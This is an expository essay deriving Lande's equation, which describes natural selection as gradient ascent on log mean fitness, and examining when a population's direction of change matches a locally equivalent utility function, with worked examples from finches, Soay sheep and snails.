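# Natural selection as gradient ascent on log fitness, and what it implies about evolved agents as utility maximisers

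## Background: traits, fitness, inheritance and utility

Natural selection changes a population because individuals with some traits leave more offspring than individuals with others. In the 1970s, the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation for this change in quantitative genetics, the branch of biology that studies traits which vary by degree, such as height or bill size. Under certain conditions, a population's average traits move over one generation in a direction that raises the logarithm of fitness, where fitness is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect. Gradient ascent is a process that steps repeatedly up the slope of a function, and *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) describes Lande's equation as "literally gradient ascent".

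Gradient ascent is a standard method for maximising a function. If selection pushes a population uphill on log fitness, do its members therefore maximise log fitness? Economists describe a person who chooses consistently as maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how much that person prefers each outcome. Log fitness might seem to play the same role for a finch or a human being.

The question interests writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Evolution is an optimising process that produced agents with goals of their own. Training a neural network is also an optimising process, and these writers want to know whether it could likewise produce a system whose goals differ from its training target.

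### Two measurements on a finch

Biologists have measured the bills of the medium ground finch, *Geospiza fortis*, in the Galápagos since the 1970s. A bird's bill length and its bill depth from top to bottom, in millimetres, form its trait vector, z, say (10.9, 9.5). The average of these vectors over the whole population is the mean, z̄. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, an open textbook chapter, gives means of 10.63 mm for length and 9.21 mm for depth in 1976.

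Selection can act on bills only if they differ between birds. The variance of a trait is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The covariance of two traits is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when, for example, birds with longer bills also tend to have deeper ones. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

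*Genetic and phenotypic correlations in a natural population of song sparrows* (Schluter and Smith, 1986) lists standard deviations for this finch on a log scale, which convert to about 0.63 mm for length and 0.83 mm for depth. The average correlation among six bill and body traits in the species was 0.69. If we use that average as the correlation between length and depth, their covariance is about 0.36 mm². The phenotypic covariance matrix, P, is a square table with the trait variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it.

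### What offspring inherit

P describes the birds' traits as measured. Some of the differences between birds come from genes they pass on, and some from food, disease or luck during growth. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) begins from this distinction. Selection acts on the observed traits, or phenotype, so its effect within a generation can be measured without knowing anything about heredity, but the change from one generation to the next depends on genetic variation.

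An individual's breeding value is the part of its trait that it passes on to its offspring. Heritability is the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of the trait. Queller (2017) explains in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* that parents with extreme traits tend to have less extreme offspring, because their genes recombine with those of less extreme mates and because environmental effects are mostly not inherited. Field biologists estimate heritability by plotting the offspring's trait against the average of their two parents and taking the slope of the line. For the finch, LibreTexts gives 0.67 for bill length and 0.81 for bill depth. So parents with bills 1 mm longer than the population mean have chicks whose adult bills are, on average, about 0.67 mm longer than the mean.

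The same source gives a genetic correlation of 0.9 between length and depth, so genes that lengthen a bill mostly deepen it too. These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the genetic covariance matrix, G, which contains the variances and covariances of the breeding values.

| Square millimetres | Observed (P) | Inherited (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of bill length | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Variance of bill depth | 0.68 | 0.55 |
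| Covariance of length and depth | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The numbers are rough, because they combine estimates from different samples and because the observed covariance depends on the stand-in correlation. No conclusion should therefore be drawn from how close the observed covariance is to the inherited one. Subtracting G from P leaves E, the environmental part. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, writes this as P = G + E, which holds if the effects of genes add up and do not depend on the environment in which the animal grows.

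P is much easier to measure than G, but G can't always be estimated by scaling P down by a constant. Schluter and Smith found that heritability in the song sparrows of Mandarte Island, British Columbia, varied too much from trait to trait for this to work, so nobody could predict the sparrows' response to selection from measurements of their bodies alone.

Heritability also depends on the population and the place where it is measured. University of Utah's *Quantitative characters III* (2024), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with yarrow plants that the botanists Clausen, Keck and Hiesey grew at several elevations in California. Height was highly heritable within each site, but the same genotypes all grew shorter at high elevation, and some that were relatively tall at one site were relatively short at another. A G matrix estimated in one decade or on one island may therefore be a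 poor guide to another.

### Absolute, relative and Malthusian fitness

*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines absolute fitness, W, as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. Because fitness is an expectation, two identical finches have the same fitness even if a hawk kills one of them. W(z) is fitness as a function of traits z, and W̄ is the average fitness in the population.

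Relative fitness is fitness, W, divided by mean fitness, W̄. Of the 634 finches that biologists measured in 1976, 15% survived a drought into the following year. If fitness is measured by survival alone, W̄ was 0.15, and a bird whose bill gave it a 30% chance of surviving had a relative fitness of 2. Relative fitness is enough to work out which bills become more common, but not whether the population is growing or collapsing. Smith and colleagues add that it does not allow comparison between populations.

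Malthusian log-fitness, m, is the natural logarithm of fitness, W. A lineage that multiplies by 1.1 in one generation and by 1.2 in the next grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 overall. The logarithms of the two factors, 0.0953 and 0.1823, add up to 0.2776, the logarithm of 1.32. Log-fitness therefore adds across generations, and m is a growth rate per generation. It is zero for a lineage that exactly replaces itself and negative for one that shrinks.

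When growth is slow, taking the logarithm makes little difference because ln W is close to W − 1. For W = 1.01 the two values are 0.00995 and 0.01, but for W = 3 they are 1.10 and 2. *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2013) re-examines an experiment on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into a fruiting body when they starve, where a few become spores and most die. Absolute fitness followed a steep curve when plotted against the share of cooperative cells, and the original team had concluded that a standard rule for the evolution of cooperation needed generalising. Log fitness followed almost a straight line, which removes most of the reason for that conclusion.

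Biologists also use "Malthusian parameter" for growth per day or per year. This rate equals log fitness in different units only when generations do not overlap, as in annual plants. Smith and colleagues give the example of an organism that produces offspring at a rate of 0.2 and dies at a rate of 0.1. It leaves an average of 2 offspring in its lifetime, and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, it still leaves 2 offspring, but its lineage grows twice as fast. Finches live for several years and breed alongside their own young, so treating them one generation at a time is an idealisation.

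Switching between absolute and relative fitness does not change the slopes of log fitness across traits. The logarithm of W/W̄ is ln W − ln W̄, and ln W̄ is the same for every bird in the population at that moment, so subtracting it shifts the whole surface by a constant.

### Gradients

Log fitness can be drawn as the height of the ground on a map where bill length increases to the east and bill depth to the north. At any point, the ground has one slope going east and another going north. This pair of slopes is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent on the map.

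Suppose that, at the average finch bill, log fitness falls by 0.1 for each extra millimetre of length and rises by 0.3 for each extra millimetre of depth. The gradient is then (−0.1, 0.3). A bird whose bill is 0.2 mm longer and 0.2 mm deeper than average has a log fitness about 0.04 higher, because it loses 0.02 on length and gains 0.06 on depth. Adding the effects in this way is reliable for small differences, over which log fitness is nearly a plane. Biologists call the regime log-linear when this holds across the whole spread of the population.

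Field studies measure selection with two quantities. The selection differential, S, is the change in mean traits that selection causes within a generation, for example the mean bill size of the birds that survived the drought minus the mean bill size of all the birds before the drought. S combines a trait's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. The selection gradient, β, is the effect of each trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held fixed. In the Breeder's Equation, the change in mean traits in the next generation is G multiplied by β, so the population does not usually take the steepest path.

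### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. What else the numbers mean depends on the information used to construct them. *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, by Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman, explains this distinction using measurement theory. If the numbers record only a ranking, they form an ordinal scale, and any order-preserving transformation, such as taking logarithms of positive numbers, gives an equally good utility function. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to learn more about an agent's preferences by considering choices among lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes. If the agent's choices among lotteries obey certain consistency axioms, they determine a utility function up to the choice of a zero and a unit, like temperature in Celsius. The agent then chooses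 the lottery with the highest average utility.

Fitness and log fitness rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order, but as utility functions they can lead to different choices under risk. Both rank 9 offspring above 4, and 4 above 1. Suppose an agent must choose between 4 offspring for certain and a coin toss that yields either 1 or 9. If its utility is the number of offspring, it takes the toss, which yields 5 on average. If its utility is the logarithm of that number, it refuses the toss, because the average of ln 1 and ln 9 is 1.10, while ln 4 is 1.39.

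In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into the study of evolution, replacing utility with fitness and rational choice with selection. Huttegger and colleagues find this substitution less straightforward than it looks, because the scale that fitness needs depends on the equation used. In one standard model of selection, adding the same constant to everyone's fitness leaves the path of evolution unchanged, but in a close variant it can reverse the direction of evolution along part of the path.

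### Locally equivalent utility

A function U of the traits is a locally equivalent utility if its gradient at the current mean z̄ is a positive multiple of the gradient of log fitness there. U and log fitness then have the same direction of steepest ascent at z̄, and any small enough change from z̄ that raises log fitness to first order also raises U.

Many functions meet this condition. Absolute fitness does, because the gradient of ln W is the gradient of W divided by W, which is positive. So the condition doesn't determine how an agent should treat the coin toss. In the invented finch example, where the gradient is (−0.1, 0.3), x is a bird's bill length minus the mean length, and y is its bill depth minus the mean depth. The function −x + 3y meets the condition, and so does −x + 3y − 5y², which has the same slopes at the mean but decreases with depth once a bill is more than 0.3 mm deeper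 than average. Both functions give the same direction for the next small step, but for a bird with a bill of average length that is 1 mm deeper than average, the first equals 3 and the second equals −2.

A locally equivalent utility also differs from an economist's utility because it ranks traits that the organism does not choose, such as a finch's bill.

### Three meanings of "maximises"

The claim that selection makes organisms maximise log fitness could be about populations, behaviour or desires, and each version requires different evidence.

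As a claim about populations, gradient ascent on log fitness describes the direction in which average traits change, so it applies even to organisms that make no choices. The Utah slides give the example of alpine skypilots, mountain wildflowers whose larger blooms attract more bumblebees and so set more seed. The biologist Candace Galen estimated that relative fitness rose by 13% for each extra millimetre of flower width. With a heritability of about 0.5, this predicts that flowers will become 0.37 mm wider each generation. The population is ascending the gradient but has not maximised log fitness, because a nonzero gradient means that its average member could have a higher log fitness.

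An as-if maximiser is an agent whose behaviour matches the maximisation of some function, whether or not anything in the agent represents that function. Grimmer reports an argument by the biologist Alan Grafen, who set out to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were solving an optimisation problem with fitness as the goal. Such a result needs more than Lande's equation, which has no term for how an individual chooses among its options. We have to treat a rule of behaviour as a trait, such as how hard a seed must be before a finch gives up on it. Finches must differ in that rule, their chicks must inherit the differences, and selection must have had time to bring the rule near its best value.

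What an individual wants is a separate question, and it bears most directly on the debate over human goals. A finch that eats exactly the seeds that maximise its expected offspring may want the seeds themselves, or may only want to stop being hungry. Either would be a proxy preference, a preference for something that correlated with fitness in past environments. If these preferences and a desire for offspring would all lead the bird to the same seeds, an observer who recorded every seed it ate on its home island could not tell which of the three motives it had.

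## How selection produces the gradient of log fitness

The derivation of Lande's equation starts from a count of parents and offspring. Most of it is algebra that holds for almost any population. The gradient appears only in the last step, which requires the strongest assumptions.

### The Price equation

Suppose three finches have bills 9, 10 and 11 mm deep and leave one, two and three chicks respectively, with each chick credited to one parent. The parents' mean depth is 10 mm. If every chick grew a bill exactly like its parent's, the six chicks would average 10.33 mm. If the chicks of the two extreme parents instead grew bills half a millimetre closer to 10 mm, the average would be 10.17 mm. In that case, selection has raised the mean by 0.33 mm and imperfect inheritance has lowered it by 0.17 mm.

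In 1970 George Price published a general formula for this split. Let W be the number of offspring an individual leaves, z its trait, and δ the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. With E for an average over all the parents, the change in the mean is

Δz̄ = Cov(W, z)/W̄ + E(Wδ)/W̄

An individual with W offspring contributes, on average, W copies of z + δ to the next generation, so the new mean is E[W(z + δ)]/W̄. Subtracting the old mean, z̄, gives E(Wz)/W̄ − z̄ plus the transmission term, E(Wδ)/W̄. By the definition of covariance, E(Wz)/W̄ − z̄ equals Cov(W, z)/W̄. Queller considers this result the most fundamental theorem of evolution because it is true of anything we can track from one time to the next, and because the other standard results follow from it once we add assumptions.

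Setting the transmission term to zero isolates what selection does within a generation. Write w for relative fitness, W/W̄. The selection differential is then

S = Cov(w, z)

Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, derives the same formula by comparing the selected parents with the whole population. Weighting each trait value by relative fitness gives the mean of the selected parents. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, because relative fitness averages 1. Older theory dealt with breeders who kept every animal above a threshold and discarded the rest, but the covariance formula works however fitness varies with the trait. For the three finches, it gives 0.33 mm.

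### From parents to offspring

Ignoring the transmission term would double the predicted change in the finches' bills, from 0.17 to 0.33 mm. Queller calls it foolish to ignore the term for measured traits, and applies the Price equation to breeding values, g, instead. These include only what parents pass on, so the pull back towards the mean is already inside the covariance. What remains of the transmission term is usually small enough to neglect, and

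Δz̄ = Cov(w, g)

The geneticist Alan Robertson published this result in 1966. Its drawback is that nobody can measure a breeding value with a pair of callipers.

To get back to measurable quantities, we need a further assumption, which Queller calls the separation condition. It requires that breeding values be related to fitness only through a linear effect of the measured trait. The condition fails if, for example, eating well makes some finches both grow deeper bills and raise more chicks. Birds with deeper bills then have higher fitness, so S is positive, but genes for deep bills don't raise the fitness of the birds that carry them, and the next generation's bills are no deeper.

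Where the condition holds, the response for one trait is heritability times S. Heritability is G/P, so the response is also G times S/P. The ratio S/P is the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait, and this slope is the selection gradient, β. With several traits, the inverse of the matrix P takes the place of division:

β = P⁻¹S

The Breeder's Equation follows:

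Δz̄ = GP⁻¹S = Gβ

S and β can differ in sign for the same trait. Holsinger illustrates this with Lande and Arnold's data on 94 pentatomid bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of which had survived a storm. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the dead, so S for the thorax was negative, but β was strongly positive. The signs differed because bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, and selection against large wings was strong.

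So far β is the slope of a fitted line, and nothing connects it to the gradient of any function the population might be climbing.

### Lande's derivation

Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, supplied the connection. Lande wanted a theory that could be applied to fossils, which preserve traits but not gene frequencies, and began by treating mean fitness as a function of where the population is centred. If p(z) is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean z̄ and variance P, then

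W̄(z̄) = ∫ W(z) p(z) dz

Now let z̄ rise slightly. By assumption, the fitness of a bird with a given bill does not depend on the bills of other birds, so W(z) stays the same and only the bell curve moves. The curve gains height above the mean and loses it below. At each point z, it changes at the rate p(z)(z − z̄)/P, a property specific to the normal distribution. Mean fitness therefore changes at the rate

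∂W̄/∂z̄ = ∫ W(z)(z − z̄) p(z) dz / P = Cov(W, z)/P

Dividing by W̄ turns the left side into the slope of ln W̄ and the right side into S/P:

∂ ln W̄/∂z̄ = S/P = β

The same argument works with several traits, as Lande showed in a 1979 paper on the evolution of brain and body size. Putting the result into the Breeder's Equation gives Lande's equation:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the population's mean traits. The logarithm comes from dividing by W̄, which is needed because selection acts through relative fitness.

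Lande pointed out that Sewall Wright had found an equation of the same form for the frequency q of a gene variant. With constant fitnesses and random mating, q changes each generation by q(1 − q)/2 times the slope of ln W̄ with respect to q. The factor q(1 − q)/2 is a variance, like G. Wright pictured a population moving over a landscape of gene frequencies whose height is mean fitness. Lande's equation gave palaeontologists an equivalent landscape for traits they could measure.

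The selection gradient is also an average slope. Raising z̄ while the bell curve keeps its shape has the same effect as adding a small amount to every bird's trait, so W̄ changes by the average of the individual slopes, W′(z):

β = E[W′(z)]/W̄

Lande and Arnold proved in 1983 that this average slope equals the slope of the fitted line when traits are normally distributed. Their proof uses integration by parts. Statisticians call this step Stein's lemma, after a 1981 paper, and the lecture slides *Stat 8931 Aster Models Lecture Slides Deck 5* credit Lande and Arnold with inventing it independently.

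Taylor (1996), in *The Selection Differential in Quantitative Genetics and ESS Models*, argues that the average-slope formula should be better known because it still works when fitness depends on the rest of the population, as long as we take each slope with respect to the individual's own trait and hold the population's mean fixed. The link to ∇ ln W̄ does not hold in general. Lande derived the extra term that frequency-dependent selection adds to the equation, and this term can make mean fitness fall.

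Taylor also compares selection with an imaginary process in which each individual checks whether fitness is higher just above or just below its own trait value, then shifts its trait in that direction at a speed proportional to the slope. Under natural selection, finches don't alter their own bills, but birds with some bills leave more chicks than others do. For a normally distributed trait, the two processes change the population's mean by the same amount within a generation. Lande's equation therefore gives no evidence that any individual is shifting its own trait towards higher fitness.

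### The assumptions at each step

| Equation | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| Price equation | None |
| Δz̄ = Cov(w, g) | Generations do not overlap. The population is so large that luck averages out, and no individuals migrate. Neither mutation nor a change in living conditions shifts the average trait. |
| Δz̄ = Gβ | The effects of genes add up. Breeding values are related to fitness only through the measured traits. On average, breeding values rise in a straight line with trait values, and environmental variance is the same for every genotype. |
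| β = ∇ ln W̄ | The traits follow a normal distribution, with a P that does not depend on the mean. An individual's fitness does not depend on the traits of others. |

The large population matters because the Price equation uses the actual number of offspring, whereas W(z) is the expected number. In a small population, a few lucky or unlucky birds can move the mean in a direction unrelated to W(z).

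The environment may change between generations. Lande notes that the equation then applies to a changing landscape, and that the mean still moves uphill on the current one.

For a single generation, holding P fixed just means taking the derivative with respect to the mean while keeping the spread constant. Over many generations, a fixed P is a biological assumption, because a change in P would change W̄ even if the mean stayed the same. Lande argued that P usually stays roughly constant on a suitable scale of measurement. In many animal lineages, the standard deviation of a body measurement is a roughly constant fraction of its mean, so the logarithm of the measurement has a roughly constant variance.

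In 1918 Ronald Fisher argued that a trait is normally distributed in a well-mixed population if it sums small contributions from many nearly independent genes. Courau, Lambert and Schertzer (2026), in *The gene's-eye view of quantitative genetics*, start from the genes and work out when that near-independence holds. Selection reduces it by building correlations between genes. If the best value of a trait lies in the middle of the range, an animal with a gene variant that raises the trait does better if its variants of other genes lower it. For the genes to stay nearly independent, recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents' chromosomes, has to be strong enough to break up these correlations.

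*Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* derives an equation for genotype frequencies in which selection again follows the gradient of log mean fitness, multiplied by a covariance matrix. Rewriting it in terms of a trait's mean, variance and higher moments gives equations that are manageable only under special approximations, such as assuming a normal distribution.

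### Exactly log-linear fitness

Morrissey and Goudie (2022), in *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models*, discuss what may be the simplest fitness function in evolutionary theory:

W(z) = exp(a + b·z)

When each extra unit of a trait multiplies fitness W by a constant factor, Malthusian log-fitness is linear, m(z) = a + b·z, and the slope of W at any point is bW. Because b is constant, the average slope over the population is b times mean fitness W̄ for any distribution of traits, and dividing by W̄ gives b.

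Take one normally distributed trait, measured in standard deviations from its mean, so that z̄ = 0 and P = 1. Let G = 0.4, a = 0 and b = 0.1. An animal one standard deviation above the mean then has 1.105 times the fitness of an average one. Weighting the bell curve by exp(0.1z) gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on 0.1, so S = 0.1. Dividing by P gives β = 0.1, which is b. The response is

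Δz̄ = Gβ = 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

The selected parents average 0.1 standard deviations above the old mean and their offspring average 0.04 above it, so the transmission term in the Price equation is −0.06. If b and G stayed constant, the mean would take 25 generations to rise by one standard deviation.

In this example, log mean fitness is ln W̄ = bz̄ + b²P/2, which starts at 0.005. Its slope with respect to z̄ is b, the same as the slope of m. Each generation adds 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to ln W̄, so mean fitness grows by about 0.4% per generation.

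If the trait is not normally distributed, the fitted slope S/P can differ from b. Suppose the trait follows an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1, so most animals have low values and a few have very high ones. Weighting by exp(0.1z), where b is 0.1, raises the mean from 1 to 1.11. S/P is therefore 0.11, while the average slope divided by W̄ is still exactly 0.1. Morrissey and Goudie rely on normally distributed traits for most of their results because the different definitions of β then agree.

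### Log mean fitness and log fitness at the mean

Lande's equation contains the gradient of log *mean* fitness, ∇ ln W̄, where W̄ is the average fitness of a population with mean traits z̄. This can differ from ∇m(z̄), the gradient of log fitness for a single individual with those traits, because averaging W over the spread of a population smooths the fitness surface and can change its slopes.

One of the two gradients can be zero when the other is not. Suppose that every finch with a bill more than one standard deviation shallower than the current mean starves, and that all the others do equally well. A slightly deeper bill would not help a finch with an average bill, so ∇m(z̄) is zero. But if bill depth is normally distributed, selection removes the 16% of birds below the threshold and raises the mean by 0.29 standard deviations. The slope of ln W̄ is positive, because a population with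 a slightly deeper average bill would lose fewer birds, and it also equals 0.29 per standard deviation.

This matters for utility because a locally equivalent utility takes its direction from ∇m(z̄). In the starvation example that gradient is zero, so a matching utility function would not increase, to first order, with bill depth, even as selection made the population's bills deeper.

If log fitness is nearly straight across the population's spread, the gradients nearly coincide. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, gives the standard argument, which replaces the fitness function near the mean with its tangent line. For one trait this is

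W(z) ≈ W(z̄) + W′(z̄)(z − z̄)

Deviations from the mean average out to zero, so W̄ ≈ W(z̄). The covariance of the tangent line with the trait is its slope times the variance, so Cov(W, z) ≈ W′(z̄)P. Dividing by W̄ gives

S ≈ P × W′(z̄)/W(z̄) = P × m′(z̄)

Here m′ is the slope of log fitness. With several traits, the same steps give β ≈ ∇m(z̄), and the Breeder's Equation becomes

Δz̄ ≈ G ∇m(z̄)

Vanchurin's version uses the phenotypic covariance instead of G because it assumes that offspring resemble their parents perfectly on average. In the numerical example, the change under that assumption would be 0.1 per generation instead of 0.04. Vanchurin then treats evolution as a learning process, but the expansion doesn't depend on that view. Taylor credits the expansion to three groups of biologists who published it between 1991 and 1993.

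Unlike Lande's exact result, the tangent-line argument does not require normally distributed traits, but it does require the fitness function to be close to straight over the range of traits in the population. Lande's result holds however curved the function is, even if it has a sudden jump.

Part of the difference disappears in continuous time. Lion (2017), in *Theoretical Approaches in Evolutionary Ecology*, considers a population of types that breed true, each with its own per-capita growth rate. The mean trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the trait with growth rate. This covariance doesn't need to be divided by mean fitness, because growth rate is already on the Malthusian scale. If growth rate increases linearly with the trait, the covariance is exactly the trait's variance times the slope, even for the skewed exponential distribution that was a problem above.

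For moderately curved log fitness, Morrissey and Goudie found an exact relation between the gradients. They add a quadratic term, so that m(z) = a + bz + gz²/2, where g is now the curvature of log fitness and not a breeding value. If the trait is normal and g is less than 1/P, then

β = m′(z̄)/(1 − gP)

When log fitness curves downwards, as it does near an optimum, g is negative and selection on the population is weaker than the slope at the mean suggests. When log fitness curves upwards, selection is stronger, but the sign of selection is the same in both cases.

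Morrissey and Goudie applied the model to birth mass in female Soay sheep on St Kilda, in the Outer Hebrides, using the number of lambs each female produced in her lifetime. Averaged over the years, b was 1.07 per standard deviation of birth mass and g was −0.72. The slope of log fitness at the average birth mass was therefore 1.07, but β was only 1.07/1.72, or 0.62. β was smaller because it is the average slope of log fitness with each female weighted by her relative fitness. Heavier lambs later had more offspring, so they count for more in this average, and log fitness was levelling off at high birth masses.

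With one trait, as in the sheep example, the curvature changes only the strength of selection. With several traits, 1 − gP becomes a matrix, and multiplying ∇m(z̄) by its inverse can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. The direction that would most improve an average individual's log fitness may then differ from the direction of steepest ascent on log mean fitness, even before G further changes the direction in which the population evolves.

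## How accurate the local approximation is

The slope of log fitness at the average trait exactly equals the selection gradient, β, when log fitness is a straight line and the traits are normally distributed. In nature, fitness often levels off or peaks, many traits are skewed, and populations change in steps of a whole generation. Any of these can make the effect of selection differ from what the slope at the mean predicts. A locally equivalent utility takes its direction from that slope, so it describes the direction of selection only as well as the slope does.

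### Curved fitness

Suppose that fitness has a single peak at trait value θ and falls away on both sides in a bell curve:

W(z) = exp(−(z − θ)²/2ω²)

The squared width, ω², is large for a broad peak and small for a narrow one. The slope of log fitness at the mean is (θ − z̄)/ω². For a normally distributed trait with variance P, Morrissey and Goudie give the selection gradient as

β = (θ − z̄)/(ω² + P)

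As with the Soay sheep, β is smaller than the slope at the mean because it weights the fittest animals most heavily, and here those animals are nearest the peak, where log fitness is flattest. The ratio of β to the slope at the mean is ω²/(ω² + P), however far the population is from the peak.

| Squared width of the peak, ω² | Fitness one standard deviation from the peak, as a share of the maximum | β divided by the slope of log fitness at the mean |
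|---|---|---|
| 20P | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 4P | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| P | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The last column is also the share of the trait's variance that remains after selection. Multiplying the bell curve of traits by the bell curve of fitness gives a narrower one, with variance Pω²/(ω² + P). So if selection on such a trait removes 5% of its variance within a generation, β is 5% smaller than the slope at the mean.

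Field biologists already use the corrected formula. *Predicting rapid adaptation in time from adaptation in space* describes a 30-year experiment with marine snails that biologists moved to a skerry, a small rocky island. The paper models the evolution of shell length and five aspects of shell shape using a change per generation of G(θ − z̄)/(ω² + P).

With several traits, curvature can change the direction of selection as well as its strength. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of log fitness at the mean. Grimmer gives a formula for asexual populations that reads, in the notation used here,

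β = (I − HP)⁻¹ ∇m(z̄)

where I is the identity matrix. The formula requires normally distributed traits and a log fitness that is close to quadratic within several standard deviations of the mean. When HP is small, the inverse is close to I and β is close to ∇m(z̄).

Suppose two uncorrelated traits each have a variance of 1, and the fitness peak has a squared width of 1 for the first trait and 20 for the second. If the slope of log fitness at the mean is 0.1 for both traits, ∇m(z̄) points midway between the two axes. But β is (0.05, 0.095), which is almost twice as large for the second trait.

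The selection differential, S = Pβ = (P⁻¹ − H)⁻¹∇m(z̄), always points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient ∇m(z̄), because the matrix multiplying the gradient is positive definite. Under these assumptions, the average selected parent therefore lies uphill from the population mean, to first order, on log fitness and on any locally equivalent utility.

That guarantee fails if the peak is lopsided. Suppose a normally distributed trait has a variance of 1, and the fitness peak has a squared width of 1 below θ but 4 above it. When the population mean is at θ, the slope of log fitness at the mean is zero. But animals below θ lose more fitness than animals the same distance above it, so β is 0.15. If the trait stays normal with the same variance, selection stops moving the mean only when it is about 0.45 standard deviations above θ. When the mean is between θ and that point, the slope at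 the mean is negative and β is positive, so a locally equivalent utility would point in the opposite direction to selection.

In *Asymmetric selection and the evolution of extraordinary defences*, Urban, Bürger and Bolnick derive this displacement in general and find that populations usually settle towards the flatter side of the peak. They use this result to explain why some organisms evolve seemingly excessive defences against enemies. If too little defence reduces fitness much more than too much, the average animal ends up with more defence than is best for it.

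### Skewed traits

Skew separates two quantities that Lande and Arnold proved equal for normal traits: the slope of the fitted line, S/P, and the average slope of relative fitness. With log-linear fitness, the average slope is always b, the slope of log fitness. In the earlier example of an exponentially distributed trait with a variance of 1, weighting by fitness raises the mean from 1 to 1/(1 − b), so that

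S/P = b/(1 − b)

The error was small for b = 0.1, but for b = 0.5 the fitted slope is 1.0, twice the average slope.

Which of the two predicts evolution depends on where the skew comes from. Morrissey and Goudie state that G times the average slope gives the response if breeding values are normally distributed. With log-linear fitness, this follows from treating the trait as the sum of a breeding value and an independent environmental effect. Fitness is then the product of a factor for each, and the environmental factor cancels when we compare animals with different breeding values. A normal distribution of breeding values with variance G therefore shifts by exactly Gb, however skewed the environmental effects are.

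The following figures use b = 0.5, a breeding-value variance of 0.4 and an environmental variance of 0.6. One component is exponentially distributed and the other is normally distributed.

| Change in the mean per generation | Skewed environmental effects | Skewed breeding values |
|---|---|---|
| Actual response | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| G times the average slope | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| G times the fitted slope, S/P | 0.28 | 0.24 |

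When the breeding values are skewed, both predictions are too low. Only Robertson's formula, the covariance of relative fitness with breeding values, is correct in both columns. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* attributes such failures to offspring traits not changing linearly with parental traits. Two groups of parents with the same mean but different variances can then have offspring with different means. Since S depends only on the parents' mean, it is no longer enough to predict the response.

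Skew can also produce the appearance of selection in a population that has stopped evolving. Suppose most birds in a population lay their eggs near the best date, but hunger delays a few by weeks. The late birds raise few chicks, so the successful parents laid earlier than average and S is negative. Genes for early laying gain nothing from this, because hunger caused the delay. In *Selection on skewed characters and the paradox of stasis*, Bonamour, Teplitsky and colleagues (2017) analyse this situation using the laying dates of birds, which have often changed less than measured selection predicted. They find that skewed environmental effects make the fitted slope point away from the long tail even at equilibrium. Skewed breeding values can instead hold the mean away from the optimum, which causes selection towards the tail. Researchers can tell the cases apart by estimating the average slope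 or the genetic covariance between the trait and fitness.

*Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* includes a term for the trait's skew in its equation for a population approaching a bell-shaped fitness peak. Near the optimum, this term pushes the mean away from the thicker tail. When the mean is more than ω from the optimum, the term pushes it towards the thicker tail, because fitness, unlike log fitness, curves upwards there.

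Vanchurin derives a general correction for skew by adding a second-order term to the tangent-line argument. For log-linear fitness and the exponential trait, the corrected estimate is b + b². At b = 0.1 this gives 0.11, which is nearly exact, but at b = 0.5 it gives 0.75 instead of 1.0. Vanchurin then rewrites the correction in terms of log fitness and keeps only its curvature, dropping the square of its slope. This simplification is unsafe under strong directional selection. When fitness is log-linear, the curvature is zero and the dropped term is the entire correction, so the simplified formula gives no correction.

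### Overshooting a peak

Continuous gradient ascent cannot overshoot a peak. *Stability of Equilibria in Modified-Gradient Systems* (Ridenhour and Ridenhour, 2016) proves a version of this for Lande's equation in continuous time. A population that starts close enough to an isolated peak of log mean fitness stays near it, however G changes. But many organisms have separate generations, so their mean traits change by Gβ in a single step each generation. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) shows that the earlier result fails in this case unless the steps are short enough.

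In Ridenhour's simplest example, log mean fitness is −ax²/2, where x is the mean's distance from the peak and a is the downward curvature. The slope is −ax, so each generation multiplies the distance by 1 − Ga. The table shows this for a population that starts at a distance of 1.

| G times a | Behaviour | Example | Position in the next three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Approaches the peak from one side | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
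| Between 1 and 2 | Overshoots, but gets closer each time | 1.7 | −0.7, 0.49, −0.34 |
| Exactly 2 | Jumps back and forth forever | 2 | −1, 1, −1 |
| More than 2 | Moves further away each time | 2.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 |

The general theorem covers any number of traits and lets G change over time. It assumes that, near the peak, the gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most Ld, where L is a constant. The largest eigenvalue of G is the genetic variance in the direction where it is greatest. If this eigenvalue never exceeds 2/L, the peak is stable, meaning that a population that starts close enough to it stays close.

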